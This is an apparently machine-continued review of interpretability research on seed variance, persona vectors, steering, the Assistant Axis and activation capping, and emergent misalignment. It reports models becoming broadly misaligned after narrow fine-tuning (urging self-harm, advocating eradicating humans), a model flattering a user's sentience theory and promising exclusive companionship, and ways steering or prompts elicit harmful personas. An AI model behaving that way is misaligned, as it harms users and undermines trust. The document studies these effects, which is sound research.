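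A theoretical result appears to contradict the formula. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples that time, whereas the formula predicts that it falls by a third.

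The two results probably reflect different effects of a longer context. A longer context helps the head form by giving the model more tokens per update and, in real text, more repeated pairs. But it also adds more wrong positions the head could attend to. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this drawback outweighs the benefits in artificial retrieval tasks, and may do so in language models once the benefits level off. They saw signs that the head forms later at very long contexts, but have not established that the extra wrong positions are the cause.

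### When success depends on the seed

Induction heads form at a predictable point in training in models of very different sizes, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps are real. Some attribute them to measures such as exact-match accuracy, on which a partly correct answer scores zero.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation, based on how results vary between seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well, others doing badly, and few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

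A hypothetical example shows how this can look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and each larger model succeeds more often:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model of each size will most likely see a jump from 5% to 90% between sizes 2 and 3. Another researcher with different seeds could easily see the jump one size earlier or later.

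Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the clusters were not an artefact of exact-match scoring. Networks with too few layers or heads never succeeded. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The size at which a capability appears in a single series of models is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum size that can learn it.

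The researchers found a similar split in larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times takes a lot of compute, so they randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and continued training each model with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data consisted of test-style questions, runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups differed mostly in whether a run had learned to answer in the required format. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. The pattern can therefore occur in language models, but resetting the top layers of a trained network may not produce the same variation as training from scratch.

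In a third task, adding layers made each run apply one rule more consistently, but different runs still learned different rules. Models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, applying neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule perfectly, much as some of the bracket networks had learned to count.

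### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models with many copies saved during training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In the main task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token.

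All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size trained with different seeds learned it at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies, which are 1,000 updates apart for most of training.

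The researchers then ran the earlier copy, from just before the ability appeared, but replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the later copy. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the later copy's performance. These heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, which are the two roles in an induction circuit. Since the replacement changes only where the heads attend, the earlier copy must already have been able to use the information once it arrived.

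The researchers chose those 16 heads because replacing each one alone had a large effect on the same prompt, so the test shows that such a set exists but not that the model always relies on it. When they repeated the selection on several prompts, the sets overlapped on average about five times as much as expected by chance, though in one seed the overlap was barely above chance. The learning times also differed between prompts within a single model.

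Artificial tasks suggest why some patterns take so long to find. In one, the model had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The rule was equally simple for rows of any length, but the model took longer to start learning when the rows were longer. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells, it started learning almost immediately. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often.

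These patterns depend only on position, whereas an induction head must find a token by its content. Baherwani and colleagues note that induction heads may therefore behave differently. In their Pythia experiments, even small models learned simple repetition early, such as completing "atten-" with "tion" after seeing the word once. The random delays affected harder prompts.

### What recurs from one run to the next

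The Pythia seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to five existing ones, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. By its measure of final accuracy, only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. In the other runs, accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000 and followed a similar course among models of the same size.

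Similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models disagree on 37.5% of the questions. Around the early peak, the models tended to choose the same wrong answers, which probably explains the higher agreement.

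Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall in the models' predictions of ordinary text. They compared the full probability distributions that two seeds $p$ and $p'$ give for the next token $s$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. With five seeds for each of the five Pythia sizes, its average went through four phases:

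| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nearly constant | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16–256 | Fell sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rose sharply | Starting to use context |
| From 2,000 | Fell slowly in larger models | Refining their use of context |

In the third phase, the models became better at prediction but less like one another. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 10%, because that is how common the word is. Later, one gives it 60% and the other 30%. Both now have a lower loss, but their predictions differ.

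The last phase began as in-context learning improved, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. The learning rate also peaked at about this time, so the timing is weak evidence for their suggestion. In the smallest models, the difference between seeds hardly fell again and was about as large at the end of training as at the start. All runs ended up making similar predictions for common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", but for rare words the seeds differed more at the end of training than before it began.

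Heads specialised for abilities other than copying can also form at similar times across training runs. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads came to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and performance approached its final level by step 2,000. Ablating the heads impaired performance. They reproduced the analysis of training in the model's other seeds. The heads were sensitive to the position and part of speech of the deciding word, so the skill that recurs in this small model may be fairly narrow.

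### Properties of a recipe and properties of a run

A training recipe is the architecture, the data and the optimiser settings, but not the random seed. If a language model has at least two layers, enough repetition in its data and a long enough context, it learns simple copying from context whatever the seed, and its induction heads form at about the same time. Apart from occasional outlying runs, the broad course of accuracy and the predictions for common words also depend on the recipe rather than the seed.

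For abilities with bimodal results, the training recipe determines only the probability that a run succeeds. A claim such as "Pythia models with 31 million parameters can complete this string" is therefore not well defined without the number of seeds that succeed. A single successful run is compatible with almost any success rate. Even ten successes out of ten leave some uncertainty, because a recipe that succeeds 74% of the time would produce that result in about one case in twenty.

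The location of a circuit varies between training runs: Wang and colleagues found that different heads did the copying in each of their four seeds. Models from different runs also differ in many of their answers to particular test questions, in much of what they predict about rare words, and, in the question-formation task, in the grammatical rule they learn.

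## Character traits as directions in a model's activations

An induction head does one narrow job, and researchers can check it token by token. A character trait such as flattery or humour shows up across whole replies on many subjects, so it is harder to know which heads or neurons to examine. Researchers have mostly looked for traits as directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space, and the model's activation along such a vector rises and falls with the trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues computed these vectors for the traits of evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called them persona vectors.

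### How to build a persona vector and steer with it

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers put the same questions to a model under two kinds of instruction, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. A second model, acting as judge, scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the replies that pass on both. For each of these, they average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the reply. If $\bar h^{+}$ is the average for replies with the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ the average for replies with its opposite, the persona vector is

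$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, but not other features that accompany the trait. If a model's humorous replies are also more informal, a vector for humour will contain some informality.

Steering adds the vector to the activations $h$ at that layer while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

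Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so $c$ is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of $v$ itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled $v$ because activations grow during training, and they wanted the same $c$ to produce the same relative push at every stage.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and activations averaged (5, 3) for humorous replies and (2, −1) for serious ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). With $\mu = 5$ and $c = 0.4$, steering adds a vector of length $c\mu = 2$ in that direction, which is (1.2, 1.6), so an activation of (4, 1) becomes (5.2, 2.6). Its projection on the direction, 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, rises from 3.2 to 5.2. The component at right angles to the direction stays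 the same. A negative $c$ suppresses the trait.

### Reading off a trait and causing it

A projection by itself shows only a correlation. A direction that tracked informality would give high values for humorous replies even if the model never used it to produce a joke. Steering adds a vector to the activations without changing the prompt or the weights, so if the replies become funnier, the vector caused the change.

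A direction can detect a trait well but have little effect on the model's behaviour when used for steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. For each trait, they fitted a direction that predicted the characters' scores from the model's activations. These directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that contradict it. Steering for extraversion also changed which five of ten statements the model picked as true of itself. But steering had limited influence on open-ended writing, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. This may be partly because they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas persona-vector studies keep adding it throughout the reply.

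Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will disturb the output, so a steering experiment also needs a comparison with random vectors, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues included. Even then, a positive result shows only that the model responds to the vector. To find out whether the model relies on that direction without steering, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether the trait weakens.

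### Four traits through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used persona vectors to study when a model acquires its traits. They built vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each of 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A model at this stage does not follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who might be malicious in one version and kind in the other. They had the model continue sentences about Alex, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's lost wallet.

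Moskvoretskii and colleagues could build working steering vectors for character traits from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Steering towards evil reached its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining. They suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, while humour needs a command of language that the model was still acquiring.

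The vectors kept changing direction, mostly early in training. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The earliest and final vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. This is still far from chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.05.

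Early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although later ones generally had more effect. A step of length 1 along an early vector moves the activations 0.3 along the final one, so it should have some effect even if only the final direction matters. The result is good evidence that the finished assistant's traits originate in early pretraining, but the direction changed a lot afterwards.

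OLMo's developers turned the predictor into an assistant in three stages. They trained it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training), and finally on problems whose answers a program can check. Steering towards impoliteness became less effective after the first stage, but steering towards evil and sycophancy did so only after preference training. The last stage made little further difference. The vectors still had some effect after every stage. This fits the persona selection model, the view that post-training picks out a character the pretrained model could already play.

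The main results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, which has different training data and a different tokenizer. The vectors already worked in its earliest available copy, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, though that is too late to confirm the figure of 0.22%. However, vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant.

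This method cannot detect a trait until the model can write coherent text that expresses it. Copies of OLMo from before 0.22% of training could not do this, so the directions may have formed earlier, perhaps in a weaker form. The method would also miss a trait that made no difference to the average activation. The study did not alter the training data, so it shows roughly when the directions appear but not which texts produce them.

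### The Assistant among 275 characters

A chat assistant has many traits at once, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the whole character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a debugger, a bard and a ghost, and give 1,200 replies in each role. They computed a vector for each role by averaging the activations over the replies that a judge accepted as in character.

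They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most, and so on. The first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles fell in a very similar order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, their activations lay within 3% of the consultant end of the range on this component, but much nearer the middle on the other main components.

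The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. It points in much the same direction as the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The first component depends partly on the list of roles, which another language model wrote. The agreement between models is therefore better evidence that they arrange these particular characters similarly than that the axis is the main dimension of all possible characters.

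Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the finished Gemma's replies through the pretrained version of the model, they found nearly the same components. This shows that the pretrained model represents the differences between the characters, but not that it would produce them. So they also steered the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 with the axis from the finished models, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe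 therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. The axis probably became associated with being an AI during post-training.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

Lu and colleagues next tracked the models' position on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed in their usual range when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from the Assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three language models played the user.

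Where a reply fell on the axis depended most on the user's latest message. The content of that message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model can still drift gradually if the user's messages change gradually. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and pressure to describe its own inner experience moved it away.

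In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen's first replies were hedged, but its position on the axis fell as the user pushed back. It eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned their family was worried. In another conversation, a model promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people.

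A model can keep behaving like an assistant while it codes and still answer unrelated questions differently afterwards. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points to ask an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge scored how assistant-like each answer was on a scale from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Models that normally say they have no preferences named Python instead. The shift appeared early in a session and did not grow.

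Results varied widely between models. Among those Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, the average drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Most of the 23 models in the first comparison read a transcript that a different model had written, so the test does not show how far they would shift in sessions of their own.

### Activation capping

If drift causes the bad replies, keeping the model near the Assistant end should prevent them. Ordinary steering would push every activation, including those that are already in the usual range. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection on the axis and corrected only the activations below it:

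$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ now has length 1. For example, let the axis be (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum 4. An activation of (4, 1) has a projection of 3.2, which is 0.8 too low. Capping adds 0.8 times the axis and gives (4.48, 1.64), whose projection is exactly 4. An activation of (5, 3) has a projection of 5.4, so capping leaves it alone.

The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of projections from a large sample of replies, most of them in character. This was close to the Assistant's average projection. Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

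With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues measured the fall in harmful replies on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it does not estimate the benefit in everyday use. They also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these tests, which probably makes the 60% figure slightly too high.

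For ordinary conversations, the evidence is a few replayed cases. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously with the user who had the theory of sentience, and it supported the withdrawn user but also suggested contact with other people. The simulated users' messages were unchanged from the original conversations, so these cases do not show how a conversation would develop if the user could respond to the capped model.

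### Why the same push does not always work

Even when a steering vector works on average, it can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour. Each training pair contains one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in the same direction as their average.

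Suppose one behaviour has two training pairs, with activation differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. For a second behaviour, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the average is (1, 0) and each similarity is only 0.32. Steering moves every input's activations in the direction of the average, which closely matches both differences for the first behaviour but neither for the second.

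Braun also found that steering worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Researchers can therefore check in advance where a vector is likely to fail. Braun concludes that unreliable vectors poorly approximate, in linear form, something the model represents in a more complicated way. The evidence comes from one older model and a forced choice between answers, so steering could work differently in open-ended replies.

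How well steering works also depends on the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was resistant. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable. The largest gains were for traits that the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole and sycophancy.

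Steering may have little effect on a natural trait simply because the trait is already near its maximum. Zeng and colleagues only steered towards each trait, so their results do not show whether steering away from patience or helpfulness would reduce those traits.

Vectors for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", so a push of length 1 towards nervousness is also a push of 0.6 towards carelessness. Steering towards nervousness did raise carelessness too, though by a smaller amount. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other, and both scores fell well below what each vector achieved alone. Pairs that included a natural trait never failed in this way.

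### Different prompts, different vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three vectors for evil from the same pretrained model, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. They then tried every vector on every kind of text and measured how many points it added to the score for evil:

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
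|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The results depended more on the kind of text tested than on the vector used. But the dialogue vector produced more characters who justified harm with ideals than the others did, and very few who enjoyed it. Braun likewise found that seven types of prompt gave distinct vectors with similar overall performance.

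Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the change in the output is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each activation. If the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and its output depends only on the first number. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the activations then has the same effect on the output, even though the two directions are 79 degrees apart. Steering alone therefore cannot show which of the two the model uses to represent the trait.

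Venkatesh and Kurapath supported this with tests on five traits in two models. Adding a random direction at right angles to a steering vector made little difference to the results. They also found that vectors from two methods scored about the same, even for a pair with a similarity of −0.54. That pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect. The matrix $J$ also changes with the input, so a direction that has no effect on later layers for one prompt may affect them for another.

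These results weaken the claim that a particular vector is the model's representation of a trait more than they weaken the case for using steering to control a model. A persona vector is better understood as one of a family of directions with similar effects.

### A language model as judge

Another language model, the judge, assigns nearly all these scores and also selects the replies that go into a persona vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work with a different judge. The new vectors were almost the same as the old ones, with similarities of at least 0.93 for each of the four traits, but the scores changed more. The dialogue vector's effect on dialogue rose from about 19 points to about 46, and the dialogue vector replaced the description vector as the best on average.

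Zeng and colleagues had two models judge replies from a third, and the two sets of scores followed similar curves as steering grew stronger, though only for three traits. The choice of judge matters more when the effect is small. When Ding and colleagues extended their study to 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, their main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.17 points, but another judge's rose by 0.12. The judges still agreed on which models shifted more than others. One judge's scores are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the size of an effect, and more reliable for the large differences between steered and unsteered replies than for small amounts of drift.

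### Is the direction the whole mechanism?

A steering vector takes effect only when later layers respond to it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare persona vectors to gates that open a large set of circuits already present in the weights. They cite experiments in which steering worked in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones, which fits the idea that the gate has to open before the circuits run. However, Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers, and the best layers for capping were 70–90% of the way through the network.

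If Beckmann and Butlin are right, the direction is one part of a mechanism that also includes whatever sets its strength and whatever responds to it. Researchers can write down all of these parts for modular addition, but they usually know only the direction for a character trait.

The Assistant character may also correspond to more than one direction. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They found several features that produced different aspects of the Assistant's behaviour. Strengthening some of them made the model step out of a role and comment on how it would play it. Strengthening others kept the model in character but gave the character the Assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help.

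These features also suggest that a model playing a character keeps much of the Assistant and adds to it, rather than becoming its opposite. Depending on the layer, the Assistant shared between 24 and 44 features with characters the model played, and between one and seven with characters in stories it wrote. Danilov and colleagues also found features for an immersed, theatrical state, which sometimes activated in the default Assistant when a user expressed strong emotion. They propose that this state corresponds to drift along the Assistant Axis.

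The most direct evidence against a single direction comes from Ding and colleagues. After part of a coding session had shifted Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant, they steered it back along the axis. Stronger steering steadily restored the projection, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24 points. The researchers steered at only one layer and did not check whether steering had damaged the model's fluency. Lu and colleagues needed several layers for capping to work, so steering at more layers might have worked better.

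Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that the Assistant is fully linear, and expect some of it to lie in the weights and never appear as an activation. Zeng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that have begun to examine these missing parts by tracing the control of persona to particular attention heads.

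## How post-training changes many behaviours at once

The examples used in post-training cover a tiny fraction of what users will ask, but they affect how the model responds to almost everything. Sometimes they change behaviour that none of them touched on. For example, training a model on faulty computer code can make it give malicious answers to personal questions. An explanation has to account for why such different behaviours change together.

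### One character behind many behaviours

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that these behaviours change together because they belong to one character. Predicting a speech or a forum post requires some model of the person writing it, so a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea, which other researchers had discussed since 2022.

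One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) as Bayesian updating, in which each example changes the probability of every character.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant could be either a careful programmer $C$ or a saboteur $S$, and the saboteur starts with a probability of 0.1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. Each faulty answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then multiplies the odds on the saboteur by 50:

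$$\frac{P(S \mid x, y)}{P(C \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, S)}{P(y \mid x, C)}$$

The saboteur's probability rises to 4.8% after one faulty example, 71% after two and 99% after three. A saboteur would probably also give dangerous medical advice, so such advice becomes more likely even though no example was about medicine.

The result depends heavily on which characters are available. Suppose there is also a careless programmer, who starts at 5% and leaves holes as often as the saboteur. The careless programmer stays fifty times as probable as the saboteur however many faulty examples follow, so the model ends up careless rather than malicious. The theory could therefore have explained the opposite finding just as easily. It predicts broad harm only if the training examples look more like sabotage than carelessness, and researchers would have to establish that separately.

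Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Someone who uses those names is much more likely to be writing in that period than today. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its fine-tuning had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

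The theory also implies that the pretrained model already contains the ingredients of the Assistant's behaviour. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tests this by examining how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can understand by questioning the pretrained version.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

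*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the insecure code had an educational purpose. So neither training on code nor training on insecure code is enough by itself to cause the effect.

The persona selection model explains both comparisons, but only after the fact. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites a survey, conducted before publication, in which experts found the result highly unexpected. The same paper reproduced the effect in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters. It also produced the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest possible change to a weight matrix. With better datasets, 99% of the misaligned models' answers were coherent, up from 67% in earlier work.

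Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that flawed training data need not involve code to cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset had this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so fine-tuning can cause the effect without undoing safety training.

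They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, scoring each answer but giving the model no written examples to imitate. Rewarding incorrect answers still made it broadly misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written answer, which suggests that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the misaligned model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

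A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. But Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution, becoming broadly misaligned, is more efficient and stable than the narrow one (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. No schedule made the model meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. As with the bracket networks, the data allow more than one solution, and training seems to strongly favour one of them.

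### Asking for the fault during training

If training on faulty code changes the Assistant because of what the code implies about the character writing it, changing the prompt should change the effect. In the illustration, suppose the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and the careful programmer and the saboteur each comply 90% of the time. Since both are equally likely to write the code, the example doesn't change the odds between them.

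Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and two papers of that name tested it in 2025. In a small experiment from one of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), training favoured playful, brief replies. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but learned almost none of the brevity. In some conditions, however, the method pushed a trait below its starting level.

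The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The trained models rarely behaved badly under ordinary conditions, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment, and even "You write secure code" brought out some.

The models had therefore learned the harmful behaviour but mostly showed it in contexts resembling their training. This fits the idea that a prompt changes what the model learns about its default character. But the simple calculation, in which a requested fault changes nothing, does not predict that a prompt asking for secure code would trigger misalignment.

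### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the misaligned models. This is the kind of learned dictionary of features that Danilov and colleagues used on the Assistant. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, then steered the model with each one to see which affected misalignment.

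Ten features had the strongest effects. The most powerful, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, while steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. This suppression is some evidence that the misaligned models depend on the feature, though steering away from a feature is not the same as removing it. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm.

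The toxic persona feature was also already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were faulty, though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was faulty.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors also makes it more plausible that training selects a character much as a prompt does. Marks and colleagues recount that training data, system prompts and examples in the context could all move a model along these vectors, so training and prompting may change the same internal quantity. Chen and colleagues could also break down the vector for evil into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text of those kinds.

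*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four models with public weights. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They did not retrain a model without those stories, so the search shows what the features represent but not that this text created them.

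Marks and colleagues caution that features a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret with current tools than features it learns in post-training. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features even if the new ones mattered just as much, which could bias all these findings. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions. That percentage is too low if new features are harder to find.

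### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, after which the second round of risky advice had little effect.

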